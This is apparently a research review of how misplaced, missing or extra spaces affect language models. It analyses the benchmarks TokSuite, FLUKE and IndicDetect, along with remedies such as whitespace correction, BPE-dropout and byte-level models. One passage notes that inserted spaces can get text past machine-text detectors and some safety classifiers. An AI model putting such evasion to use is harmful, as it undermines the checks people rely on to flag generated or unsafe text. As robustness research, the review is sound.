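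The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that space edits generally do more damage than typos, and it gives some reason to think they do less when a model only has to understand a text. Tasks that require exact copying, such as writing code, may be different. Space edits can't be ranked even roughly against synonym swaps, because most of the published figures for synonym swaps come from attacks that changed the meaning of the text.

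### A matched comparison

A fair test would apply each type of edit to the same words in the same texts and keep the number of edits, the token-edit distance and the readability of the result equal. The toy vocabulary from the first section shows why the number of edits and the token-edit distance are not the same. Each distance is from [the, ␣cat].

| Edit | Text | Tokens | Token-edit distance |
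|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a space | thecat | the, cat | 1 |
| Insert a space | the c at | the, ␣c, ␣at | 2 |
| Delete a letter | the ct | the, ␣c, t | 2 |
| Swap two letters | the cta | the, ␣c, t, a | 3 |

"The c at" and "the ct" would make a good pair for comparing space edits with typos. Each is one character edit and a token-edit distance of 2 from "the cat", but the first keeps all the letters and adds a false word start, while the second only loses a letter. Over many such pairs, any difference in accuracy would come from those two features instead of the amount of change. Synonyms are harder to match. A single-token synonym has a distance of 1 however many letters it changes, and Tao and colleagues' results suggest that changing a word has a larger effect than its token-edit distance implies.

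Measuring readability requires tests with people, who could answer the same questions as the models or be timed as they read. Asking whether they notice an edit isn't enough, because TextBugger's inserted spaces were the easiest edits to spot, yet a reader can put "aw ful" back together at once. The tests would also reveal edits that change the right answer, such as swapped digits and false synonyms, which researchers could then leave out.

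If an attacker chooses the edits, a fair comparison should also allow the same number of attempts for each kind. A seven-letter word has six places to insert a space but 175 possible single-letter replacements, so an unlimited search would favour typos even if a typical typo did no more harm than an inserted space. If the edits are random, the comparison should cover several edit rates, because the damage from inserted spaces can follow a U-shaped curve, so the ranking at one rate may not hold at another.

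## How do robustness benchmarks treat spaces, and how does that change their results?

A robustness benchmark applies many kinds of edit to the same questions and usually reports one average. Space edits are a small part of that average, and they vary between benchmarks. Some benchmarks delete the space between two words, some insert a space inside a word, and some only widen existing gaps. These edits differ in how much they harm a model's performance, so its measured robustness depends partly on which ones the benchmark uses.

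The table lists three recent benchmarks alongside three sources of space edits from earlier sections. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş et al., ICML 2026) compares tokenisers. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong et al., 2025) measures how small changes in spelling, grammar or meaning affect six models on four language tasks. *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu et al., 2026) tests programs that try to tell machine-written text from human text in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil.

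| Benchmark or toolkit | Space edits | How it reports them |
|---|---|---|
| *TokSuite* (2026) | Deletes spaces, spaces text out, adds invisible zero-width characters | A score for each |
| *FLUKE* (2025) | Deletes one space between two words | Inside a "punctuation" score |
| *IndicDetect* (2026) | Lengthens gaps between words | A separate score |
| *Brittlebench* (2026) | Inserts a space inside words, adds runs of one to ten spaces | A score for each |
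| *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) | Inserts spaces inside words, lengthens gaps as a control | Curves for each |
| *perturber* (2026) | Inserts, deletes or doubles a space | A score for doubling only |

Altıntaş and colleagues cite older collections that cover noisy text, including AdvGLUE (2021) and NL-Augmenter (2023), and describe them as focused on synthetic edits and on edits chosen to fool a model. Their own benchmark uses edits written by native speakers.

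### One name, several tests

In their main text, Devalla and colleagues describe their "whitespace addition" edit as random insertions and deletions of whitespace that break up tokens, and they cite *RAID* (2024), an English benchmark with over six million machine-written texts. The formal definition in their appendix is much milder. The program adds one space to each existing gap it picks, so every word stays whole.

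The number of added spaces is

k = max(1, ⌊θ ÷ 100 × number of gaps⌋)

where θ is a percentage, about 20 according to the main text. A text with 100 gaps therefore gets 20 extra spaces. The program may pick the same gap twice, so on average about 18 gaps become wider. Wider gaps hardly affected scores in Tong and colleagues' tests, unlike spaces inside words. A reader who knew only the name "whitespace addition" could not tell which of the two a detector had withstood.

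Labels for spacing changes also vary within a single benchmark. In the English part of *TokSuite*, "space removal" means running words together. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so for the Chinese part the annotators first wrote the question in Pinyin, the Latin spelling of Chinese, and then left out the spaces. The Turkish phrase "güns ayısı", which has a misplaced space, is listed under typos.

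### How TokSuite isolates the tokeniser

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 new models of about a billion parameters, each with a different existing tokeniser. The models had the same architecture and number of training steps, and they drew their text from the same collection in the same order. The collection was 40% English, with the rest divided equally among Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. Any token that two tokenisers shared also had the same starting vector in both models.

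Differences between the finished models therefore come from the tokenisers. They don't show which feature is responsible, because the 14 tokenisers differ in algorithm, vocabulary, training text and treatment of spaces all at once.

Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because some tokenisers fit more text into a token than others. The model with ByT5's tokeniser, which splits text into single bytes, was trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with XGLM's on 477. To check whether this mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues retrained four of the models on the same text instead of the same number of tokens. The average drop for these four stayed at 0.24.

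The benchmark starts from 40 simple questions, such as "The capital of France is", each with a few possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions of each. With additional sets on arithmetic and science, the benchmark has 4,941 items. The scoring program compares the probabilities of the possible answers. These answers are usually unaltered, so the models seldom have to reproduce altered text.

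The benchmark keeps only questions that most of the models got right, so the 14 models average 95% on clean English, which leaves plenty of room to measure a drop. But some of the correct answers that got a question into the benchmark were probably lucky, and any change to the wording can turn a lucky answer into a wrong one. When annotators rephrased the English questions without introducing any error, the models still showed an average relative drop of 0.08. Part of the drop after a spacing error may therefore come from how the questions were selected rather than from the error itself.

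### Do ByT5 and TokenMonster keep their lead?

Across all categories of edit, TokenMonster had the smallest average drop, at 0.17. ByT5 and three others tied at 0.22, and the average for all 14 tokenisers was 0.24. Altıntaş and colleagues present TokenMonster and ByT5 as unusually robust and give reasons that should apply to spaces. TokenMonster uses the same token for a word with or without a leading space, whereas most tokenisers use two different ones. ByT5 has no subwords, so a spacing error changes a byte or two and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

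The next table gives the relative drops in English for nine of the tokenisers. "Styled letters" is the average over six kinds of Unicode styling, such as circled or superscript letters.

| Tokeniser | Clean accuracy (%) | Typos | Spaces removed | "Spaced" text | Styled letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 88 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| ByT5 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Tekken (Mistral) | 95 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
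| XGLM | 95 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 95 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 | 100 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| BLOOM | 100 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Multilingual BERT | 93 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Average of all 14 | 95 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

Neither TokenMonster nor ByT5 ranks first on the spacing tests alone. When spaces were removed, Tekken came first, although it has the worst average over the whole benchmark. TokenMonster tied with XGLM for second place, and ByT5 tied for ninth. On "spaced" text, TokenMonster came ninth and ByT5 thirteenth.

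The paper doesn't define "spaced". It lists the edit among letter styles, next to "hyphenated", so it probably means a space between all the letters. The scores are close to chance, which fits this reading. With four answers to choose from, a model that starts at 95% and falls to chance (25%) has a relative drop of 0.74. Comparing tokenisers on this edit therefore mostly means comparing very poor results.

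ByT5's middling score on missing spaces is evidence against the idea that broken tokens explain most of the harm. Deleting a space removes one byte from the model's input and leaves the others unchanged, yet the ByT5 model lost as much accuracy as the subword models. Typos also caused a sizable drop in the performance of Tao and colleagues' character-level model.

In English, missing spaces did about as much damage as the other kinds of noise. The average drop was 0.13 for deleted letters, 0.15 for typos, 0.16 for scanning errors, 0.17 for missing spaces and 0.18 for keyboard errors. But a model's score on typos did not predict its score on spaces, with a correlation of −0.08 across all 14 models. Llama's tokeniser was among the best on typos and below average on spaces, while GPT-4o's was the worst on typos and slightly better than average on spaces.

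These rankings are based on few questions. The English part has 1,180 questions for 42 kinds of edit, or about 28 for each kind. If the spacing test is of average size, one question changes accuracy by 3.6 points, and the gap between Tekken and ByT5 is fewer than two questions. The results are good evidence that neither ByT5 nor TokenMonster has a large advantage on spaces, but they can't establish a precise order.

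### Spaces that were not the cause

Chinese "space removal" causes the largest drop in the noise category, 0.53 on average. The edited text is compared with ordinary Chinese characters, so the edit changes the script as well as the spacing. The result therefore doesn't show that missing spaces are far more harmful in Chinese than in English.

*TokSuite* contains the right control in a different category, where annotators wrote the same questions in Pinyin with a space after each syllable. The spaced questions caused an average drop of 0.60, slightly more than the unspaced ones. Ten of the 14 models did better on the unspaced version, three did equally well, and only the model with BLOOM's tokenizer did worse. Nearly all of the drop comes from writing Chinese in Latin letters, which the models had rarely seen.

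The misplaced label affects one of the paper's main findings, that noise does more harm outside English. A simple average of the columns in its noise table gives 0.158 for the five English tests and 0.255 for the eight in other languages:

(0.26 + 0.24 + 0.18 + 0.19 + 0.24 + 0.53 + 0.17 + 0.23) ÷ 8 = 0.255

Without the 0.53 for unspaced Pinyin, the second figure is 1.51 ÷ 7, or 0.216, and the gap between English and the other languages shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. The finding still holds, but about two-fifths of the gap in this table depends on a test of romanisation that is labelled as a spacing error.

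Altıntaş and colleagues also conclude from an example in scientific notation that trivial differences in whitespace can be catastrophic, but dollar signs and braces caused the whole decline in that example. All 14 models correctly answered that a cubic metre measures volume when the unit was written as plain m^3. Eight were right when the unit was enclosed in the dollar signs that mark a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Only two were right when the 3 was also in braces, and adding spaces to the braced formula left that number unchanged.

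On average, invisible zero-width characters lowered performance in Farsi but not in Chinese. The average drop was 0.24 in Farsi and −0.01 in Chinese, where ByT5's model improved by 0.11. Farsi spelling uses some of these characters to control how letters join, so a misplaced one may carry information in Farsi that it doesn't carry in Chinese.

### Relative drops and remaining accuracy

The relative drop can hide how many questions a model still gets right. TokenMonster's model answered 88% of the clean English questions and lost 0.13 of that when spaces were removed, which leaves about 77%:

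0.88 × (1 − 0.13) = 0.77

The same calculation gives 84% for Tekken, 80% for Llama 3.2 and 79% for BLOOM. TokenMonster ties for second place by relative drop but ranks around eleventh by remaining accuracy. Only the models using the ByT5 and multilingual BERT tokenisers are clearly lower, at 74% and 71%. Remaining accuracy probably matters more to someone choosing a tokeniser for messy text.

A stronger example is a decoding method that Altıntaş and colleagues tried on their Gemma 2 model. It converts the model's token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes. The method reduced the average drop over the whole benchmark from 0.26 to 0.17, level with TokenMonster, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 86% to 65%. After the edits, the converted model would answer about 54% of the questions correctly, compared with 64% for the original.

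### Does training matter more than the tokeniser?

Altıntaş and colleagues argue that tokeniser design affects robustness more than model size or training length does. Their evidence supports this for several categories but is weakest for noise, the category in which they include missing spaces. They trained models of three sizes with Llama's tokeniser and compared them with Meta's own models, which use the same tokeniser but had far more training.

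| Model with Llama 3's tokeniser | English noise | Other languages, noise | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TokSuite*, 300 million parameters | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| *TokSuite*, 1 billion | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| *TokSuite*, 7 billion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 1B | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 3B | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The 7-billion model lost less than half as much to English noise as the smallest one. Meta's 1B model lost about half as much as the *TokSuite* model of the same size. The gap is even larger with Gemma's tokeniser, where the *TokSuite* model dropped by 0.16 and Google's own Gemma 2 2B by 0.02. Google's model differs in more than its training, but the tokeniser alone evidently doesn't determine how robust a model is to noise.

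The spacing scores are therefore useful for comparing tokenisers under equal conditions, but they probably overstate how much performance a current model would lose. The paper doesn't break down the noise scores of these larger models, so it's unclear how much they lose from missing spaces alone.

Two newer designs that group bytes into larger units also showed no advantage from reading bytes. Bolmo 1B had a drop of 0.23 on English noise, more than any of the 14 *TokSuite* models. The Byte Latent Transformer, at the same size, had a drop of 0.06, similar to that of ordinary models with long training.

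### A missing space inside a punctuation score

Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to make the edits and paid four people per item to check them. A "punctuation" edit adds a punctuation mark, changes one, or joins two words, as in "so littlemovie". Each test has about 100 items per task, and most items contain one small change.

The main score compares performance before the edit (A) and after it (B), both in per cent:

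weighted change = (B − A) × log A ÷ log 100

The second factor gives slightly more weight to losses from a high starting point. A fall from 90% to 80% counts as −9.8, and a fall from 50% to 40% counts as −8.5. When a good model is tested on 100 items, one additional wrong answer counts as about −1.

| Task | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting contradictions in a dialogue | −1.93 | −1.95 | 0.00 | +0.98 | −0.99 | −0.98 |
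| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.89 | −0.89 | +0.89 | −0.97 | −0.98 | −0.95 |
| Finding names in a text | −4.47 | +1.22 | −1.89 | −2.96 | −6.68 | −5.69 |

On the first two tasks, the punctuation edits changed the net result by no more than two answers for any model. But Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 did worse at finding names, and their losses were statistically significant at the 1% level. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute these losses to names that had run together. All the models often overlooked "DivineStyler", the name of the rapper Divine Styler without its space.

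The size of this effect is hard to infer from the score because two of the three edits under the heading don't involve missing spaces. If the three edits were equally common and the other two did no harm, the loss from missing spaces would be about three times the reported figure, or 20 points for Claude. If changed commas also caused errors, the loss from missing spaces would be smaller. Scoring missing spaces separately would settle the question without requiring new test items.

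The effect of a missing space depends on the task. A dialogue can still contradict itself when two of its words run together, but a program that looks for names has to decide where each one begins and ends, partly from the spaces. The same paper found that negation, one of the most damaging edits in the other tasks, had no significant effect on finding names. A model's robustness to an edit therefore has to be reported for a specific task.

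### One column in a ranking of detectors

*IndicDetect* reports a score for each of its seven attacks, so readers can recalculate an average without the whitespace attack. The other six are paraphrasing, deleted characters, alternative spellings, paragraph breaks, misspellings and synonyms.

Three of the eight detectors are language models that Devalla and colleagues trained on labelled examples. The other five need no such training and judge a text by how predictable it is to a language model. Binoculars, for instance, compares the predictions of two models. The table gives F1 scores for Telugu, in per cent, with the attack average both as reported and excluding the whitespace attack.

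| Detector | Whitespace only | Average of 7 attacks | Average of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa Base | 97.51 | 96.77 | 96.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.85 | 96.24 | 96.15 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large | 98.40 | 96.22 | 95.86 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 57.45 | 65.32 | 66.63 |
| Log-Rank | 62.36 | 63.91 | 64.17 |
| Log-Likelihood | 60.85 | 60.77 | 60.76 |
| Binoculars | 40.31 | 60.65 | 64.04 |
| LRR | 59.73 | 56.87 | 56.39 |

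The calculation for Binoculars is

with whitespace: (85.62 + 79.91 + 40.31 + 68.99 + 75.33 + 23.27 + 51.13) ÷ 7 = 60.65

without whitespace: (424.56 − 40.31) ÷ 6 = 64.04

Log-Likelihood's average barely changes, because its whitespace score almost equals that average. Binoculars therefore moves from seventh place to sixth, and the rest of the order stays the same. In Hindi and Tamil, removing the whitespace column changes no ranks. It also changes none in Telugu if the detectors are ranked by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one.

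The whitespace column has even less influence on the overall ranking, which averages three conditions (new subjects, new text generators and attacks). Whitespace is one of seven attacks within one of these conditions, so it has a weight of 1/21. Without it, Binoculars' overall score in Telugu rises from 74.31 to 75.44, still just below Log-Likelihood's 75.64.

So a single space edit rarely determines the ranking in a broad benchmark. This also holds for the noise table in *TokSuite*. Without the two columns on missing spaces, the tokenisers Comma, TokenMonster and ByT5 still have the three smallest average drops, at 0.150, 0.151 and 0.159, followed by BLOOM at 0.191.

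Detectors' average scores can change more than their ranks. In Hindi, lengthening the gaps was one of the milder attacks, and including it raises every detector's average. Binoculars averages 27.39 with this attack and 19.85 without it. Adding an easy spacing test to a benchmark can therefore make a system look more robust, though in Telugu the same test made Binoculars look less robust.

Some of these scores may be unreliable. For four of the five training-free detectors in Hindi, the AUROC after the whitespace attack matches the clean score from another part of the study to two decimal places. Binoculars, for example, scores 76.03 in both. Such exact matches would be surprising if the extra spaces had reached the language model, so either something removed the spaces first or the column repeats clean results. In Telugu, however, the AUROC of Binoculars fell from 86.22 to 56.63.

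The F1 scores can also be misleading. In Tamil, LRR scores about 86 under every attack, although its AUROC is mostly near 50%, the level of chance. A detector that labelled every text as machine-written would also score about 86 if three-quarters of the texts were machine-written, as in the unedited dataset.

### Should a benchmark include space edits?

One reason to include spacing perturbations in a benchmark is that they are common, both in typed text and in text from scans and PDFs. They are also easier to score than synonym swaps, because they seldom change the right answer. People can also use them to make a system fail deliberately. For example, a student could add spaces to an essay to get it past a detector, and some safety classifiers are sensitive to spacing too.

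The main objection is that a program can remove many of these edits before the model sees the text. Replacing every run of spaces with one space would completely undo the whitespace attack in *IndicDetect*, provided the original text had only single spaces. A detector that fails this test may need only one more line of code to fix it, without changing the model.

XGLM places second overall in *TokSuite* only because of the Unicode category, which includes styled letters. Its tokeniser converts most of these to plain letters before doing anything else, and its model had a drop of 0.11 in that category, compared with 0.53 on average. Averaged over the other ten categories, XGLM's drop rises from 0.217 to 0.228 while every other tokeniser's falls, leaving XGLM tied for ninth. Any of the other systems could have applied the same conversion to its input.

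The comparison is still useful for judging how a complete system behaves, since many real systems don't clean their input, but it is misleading about how well a model or a tokeniser copes with unfamiliar text.

Cleaning can also remove useful information. XGLM and multilingual BERT already reduce every run of whitespace to one space. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that the original layout can't be recovered afterwards, and that this often prevents a model from understanding program code. Removing all zero-width characters would also delete correct ones from Farsi text.

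A simple rule can't repair the other two kinds of edit. Repairing "int er nation al" or "thecat" requires knowing which words exist, and a case like "notable", which could be a misspaced "not able", also requires context. Cleaning the input would not easily remove these edits, so there is more reason to include them in a benchmark than wider gaps between words.

The objection therefore supports scoring the edits separately, but only weakly supports leaving them out. A useful benchmark would report separate scores for spaces inside words, missing spaces and longer gaps, each on the raw text and after a stated cleaning step. It would also show an example of each edit, because the edits' names are unreliable. Longer gaps are best left out of the main average because they mostly measure whether someone cleaned the input.

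## What makes models less sensitive to spacing?

Developers can clean text before the model reads it, train the model on more varied tokens, or build a model that reads bytes instead of subwords. The table shows which spacing changes each remedy could help with and what researchers have tested it on.

| Remedy | Could help with | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing repeated spaces to one | Longer gaps between words | A fixed rule with a certain result |
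| Learned whitespace correction | Spaces inside words, missing spaces | Both, but with no language model reading the result |
| Random token splits in training | Spaces inside words, in part | Typos and non-canonical tokens |
| Byte-level models | All space edits | Mostly changes to letters |

Token healing and exact byte-level sampling repair only the end of a prompt, so they do not help with a misplaced space in the middle of a text.

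### Cleaning the text first

Reducing every run of spaces to one removes longer gaps between words, but repairing "the c at" or "thecat" takes a trained model.

Bast, Hertel and Walter (2023), in *Fast Whitespace Correction with Encoder-Only Transformers*, trained a small model of 38 million parameters for this task. It works as follows:

1. The program removes repeated spaces and any spaces at the start or end of the text.
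2. It turns each character into a vector and passes the vectors through 12 layers, which use the text on both sides of each character.
3. For each character, the model predicts one of three labels: keep it, insert a space before it, or delete it.
4. The program applies the most probable label, but ignores any that would delete a letter or put a space next to another space.

The model should label the second space in "the c at" as "delete" and the "c" in "thecat" as "insert", meaning that a space is missing before it. The model can only change spaces, so it cannot rewrite a passage. Llama 3.1 8B did a lot of harm by rewriting passages when it corrected typos in its own input.

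Bast and colleagues trained on 108 million paragraphs from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with artificial spelling and scanning errors. They removed every space from 10% of the paragraphs and put a space between all the characters in another 10%. In the rest, they inserted a space at each possible position with 10% probability and deleted each existing space with 20% probability. The training therefore covered light and complete fragmentation but not the range in between, where Tong and colleagues found the largest losses in language models.

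The table gives the F1 score for changes to spaces, computed for each passage and averaged over all passages. A passage that is already correct scores 100% if the program changes nothing and 0% otherwise.

| Test text | Already correct (%) | F1 after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, spacing errors only | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Wikipedia, no spaces, with spelling errors | 4.1 | 99.3 |
| Scientific papers, scanning errors | 62.0 | 97.3 |
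| Scientific papers, PDF extraction | 64.3 | 96.1 |
| Computational linguistics papers, scanning errors | 62.0 | 87.5 |

These scores also put an upper limit on how much correct text the program could have damaged. On the PDF extracts, its average is 3.9 points short of perfect, so it wrongly changed at most 6% of the passages that were already correct, or 3.9% of all passages. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 20% for the linguistics papers. Wordsegment, an older tool that deletes all spaces and then inserts new ones, scored 62.5% on the PDF extracts, slightly worse than leaving the text unchanged.

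The program processes 213 kilobytes of text per second on one A100 data-centre graphics processor, over 900 times faster than the best earlier method, with similar accuracy. Bast and colleagues also gave 100 passages to the version of ChatGPT available in 2023. Its corrections were good, but it took 668 seconds and usually changed more than the spaces.

Bast and colleagues' program removes repeated spaces before running its model, so it would destroy the layout of code and plain-text tables. It also converts unusual characters to plain ones, which would turn 2³ into 23. A model trained on ordinary prose might split names that people write as one word, such as getUserByEmailAndPassword. It is therefore safer to apply such a program only to prose likely to contain errors, such as scanned text.

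The study measured how well the program restores spaces, but not whether a language model then answers more questions correctly. It probably would if the text had many broken words. But a few misplaced spaces reduce most models' accuracy only slightly, so correcting text with few errors may not be worth the risk of introducing new ones.

### BPE-dropout on one word

A model normally receives the same tokens for a word each time it appears in the same form. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) varied the tokens during training by making the tokeniser skip some merges at random. At each step, the tokeniser lists all possible merges, drops each one with probability p, and applies the highest-priority merge that is left. It stops when no merges are left. After training, the tokeniser drops no merges.

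With the toy vocabulary and p = 0.1, one possible run on ␣cat goes like this:

1. The tokeniser starts with ␣, c, a, t. It could merge a with t or ␣ with c. It keeps the first merge, which has a probability of 0.9, and produces ␣, c, at.
2. It could now merge c with at or ␣ with c. It drops the first and keeps the second, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9, and produces ␣c, at.
3. No merge in the list joins these two tokens, so it stops.

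This run has a probability of 0.9 × 0.09, or 8.1%. The tokeniser can also produce the tokens `␣c` and `at` by making `␣c` first. That run is equally likely, so the total probability of this result is 16.2%. The table gives the probability of every possible result.

| Tokens | Probability with BPE-dropout (%) | If all were equally likely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ␣cat | 72.9 | 16.7 |
| ␣c, at | 16.2 | 16.7 |
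| ␣, cat | 8.1 | 16.7 |
| ␣, c, a, t | 1.0 | 16.7 |
| ␣, c, at | 0.9 | 16.7 |
| ␣c, a, t | 0.9 | 16.7 |

A model trained with BPE-dropout learns that ␣c followed by at can mean "cat". A stray space inside the word gives ␣c followed by ␣at, which BPE-dropout never produces for "cat" because those tokens spell "c at". The method therefore prepares a model for words split into smaller tokens, but not for spaces inserted inside words.

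Provilkov and colleagues tested BPE-dropout on machine translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. BPE-dropout raised the score in all 12 language directions. They then added, removed or replaced one character in about 10% of the words.

| Translation | Text | Ordinary BPE | BPE-dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | Clean | 27.41 | 28.01 |
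| English to German | Misspelt | 24.45 | 26.03 |
| German to English | Clean | 32.69 | 34.19 |
| German to English | Misspelt | 29.71 | 32.03 |

The misspellings lowered the English-to-German model's score by 2.96 points with ordinary BPE and 1.98 with BPE-dropout, although neither version had trained on misspelt text. The gain is modest, and Provilkov and colleagues did not test misplaced spaces. BPE-dropout made the training texts about 1.25 times longer in tokens, but the trained models translated almost as fast as those using ordinary BPE.

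### Random splits in newer models

In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to vary how text is split into tokens. They started with StochasTok, an existing method that repeatedly picks a token at random and replaces it with two smaller tokens that spell the same text. The number of splits per original token is α, so α = 1 doubles the number of tokens in the input.

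StochasTok favours some spellings and can't reach others. It cannot split "revolution" into re, vol and ution, for example, if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because no first split leads there. Steger and colleagues therefore added three methods:

- StochasTok-uni chooses how many times to split each token in the same way as StochasTok, then gives every spelling with that many pieces the same chance.
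- Uniform-k gives the same chance to every tokenisation of the whole text with a set number of splits, including those whose tokens cross the original boundaries.
- Uniform gives every possible tokenisation of the text the same chance.

The main experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the Language Game, a set of multiple-choice spelling questions, such as which of four words contains the most b's. The table shows the fine-tuned model's accuracy with canonical tokens and with tokens drawn by the Uniform method.

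| Tokens in fine-tuning | Canonical test (%) | Random test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 94.0 | 64.2 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.1 | 94.8 | 83.1 |
| StochasTok, α = 0.5 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Uniform-k, α = 0.1 | 93.8 | 89.0 |
| Uniform-k, α = 0.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 |
| Uniform | 92.8 | 98.8 |

Even a little variation in training removed most of the loss in accuracy. The differences between fine-tuning methods were larger when a search program chose the tokens to make the model fail. Accuracy fell to 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning, but only to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-k.

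BPE-dropout also helped against these attacks, but the more even methods did as well or better at comparable strengths. The strength of BPE-dropout is hard to set because the number of splits depends on the text and the merge list. For one sample sentence, a dropout probability of 0.1 produced an average of 0.75 splits, and 0.5 produced 22.

The Language Game probably overstates the benefit of all these methods, because smaller tokens reveal a word's spelling. In another experiment that supports this suspicion, Steger and colleagues gave an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples in the prompt, either with canonical tokens or split by StochasTok. When the question itself had random tokens, the split examples raised accuracy from 70.3% to 81.8% on the Language Game, but by only 0.5 to 2.7 points on six sets of general questions.

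Random splits worked less well when used from the start of training. Steger and colleagues trained a model with 50 million parameters from scratch and measured its perplexity, where lower means better predictions. Training with α = 0.5 reduced perplexity on split text from 475 to 30 but raised it on ordinary text from 30 to 53. The model had learned to expect split tokens in its output too. Fine-tuning avoids this problem if developers split only the question and keep the answer canonical. No method slows down the finished model, because it can go back to canonical tokens.

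The paper also gives a theorem on how far a model's output can move, on average, when an attacker changes up to k tokens:

γ = √2 · ‖W‖ · (d ÷ (d − 1))² · C₁ · C₂ · √k

Here γ is the upper limit on that movement, ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights that turn tokens into vectors, d is the length of those vectors, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the model's other weights. The theorem assumes a model with one layer, vectors of limited size, and activation functions that never amplify a difference between two inputs.

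The theorem adds little to the experiments. Its proof compares two inputs position by position and requires them to have the same number of tokens, so it doesn't cover splitting a token, which adds one and shifts all the later ones. The formula also doesn't include how the model was trained. Training with random splits would lower the theorem's limit only if it led to smaller weights, which Steger and colleagues do not show. They found that the model's internal vectors for different spellings of a word were closer together after fine-tuning with random splits.

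Only one result involves anything close to a real change in spacing. On the "spaced" questions in *TokSuite*, the small model's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 22.5% when it was trained with random token splits. But the test also split the tokens of these questions at random, and 22.5% is no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

Neither study trained a language model on text with misplaced spaces. Such training would be the most direct remedy, because Tao and colleagues' results suggest that training on one kind of noise may not help with another.

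### Reading bytes

A byte-level model has no subwords to split differently, so inserting or deleting a space always adds or removes exactly one token. ByT5's scores in *TokSuite* showed that this is not enough to make a model robust.

Byte sequences are also about four times longer than token sequences. To save computing time, most byte-level models group neighbouring bytes into patches and run their largest layers only once per patch. A space can move the boundaries between patches, just as it can move the boundaries between tokens.

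Slagle's SpaceByte is the clearest case of a model whose patches depend on spacing. It starts a new patch and applies its larger layers after the first byte in each run of "spacelike" bytes, which are mainly spaces, punctuation marks and line breaks. The first letter of a word is usually the hardest to predict, so this rule puts the most computation there. The table shows how editing spaces changes the patches.

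| Text | Patches |
|---|---|
| the␣cat | the␣, cat |
| the␣c␣at | the␣, c␣, at |
| thecat | thecat |
| the␣␣cat | the␣, ␣cat |

All three edits affect where the larger layers run. A second space between the words hardly matters to most subword models, but it makes SpaceByte run its larger layers before the extra space instead of before the "c". This change stays local, whereas if the patches all had six bytes, one extra space would shift every later boundary.

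Slagle tested a version of SpaceByte with fixed-size patches. With the same training compute, it needed 1.112 bits per byte to encode a set of books, compared with 1.009 for standard SpaceByte and 0.989 for the best subword model. Patches that follow the spaces evidently help on clean text. The experiments used clean books, scientific papers and code, so they don't show how much worse SpaceByte performs when the spaces are wrong.

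### A test that mixes spaces and capitals

Several papers on byte-level models include a noise test called AntSpeak. *MambaByte* (2024) defines it as capitalising every character and padding it with spaces, so "the cat" becomes roughly "T H E C A T". *Byte Latent Transformer* (2024) uses it with four other edits: deleting 10% of characters, repeating some, capitalising all letters, and randomising case.

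*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) applied these five edits to H-Net, a byte-level model, and to a subword model trained with the same data and compute. One version of H-Net splits its patches at spaces, so testing it is the closest thing to a noise test of SpaceByte. The models were tested on HellaSwag, where guessing among the four endings scores 25%.

| Model | AntSpeak (%) | Characters deleted (%) | All capitals (%) | Average of 5 edits (%) |
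|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword, smaller | 31.1 | 29.9 | 38.9 | 30.9 |
| Bytes cut at spaces, smaller | 30.8 | 31.2 | 54.0 | 36.8 |
| Subword, larger | 31.6 | 30.7 | 43.0 | 32.3 |
| Bytes cut at spaces, larger | 31.2 | 33.2 | 60.7 | 39.8 |

The byte-level models have much better averages, mainly because of the tests of capital letters. On AntSpeak, they score slightly below the subword models. AntSpeak puts a space after every letter, which makes each letter a separate patch, so the larger layers have to process single letters after training on whole words. However, all four AntSpeak scores are so close to chance that the test could miss a real difference in either direction. AntSpeak also capitalizes the letters, so it cannot isolate the effect of the spaces.

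Newer models show the same pattern. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports a particular advantage on altered capitals, where its byte-level model scored 39.7% and Llama 3.2 scored 29.6%. The model in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) gained most over a subword model on mixed capitals, deleted characters and repeated characters. Across clean and altered questions, it averaged 29.0%, against 27.7% for the subword model. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) tests changes to letters and capitals but lists no space edits. The evidence in these papers that byte-level models are robust to noise therefore comes mostly from changes to letters and capitals, and may not extend to misplaced spaces.

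### Byte-level models made from subword models

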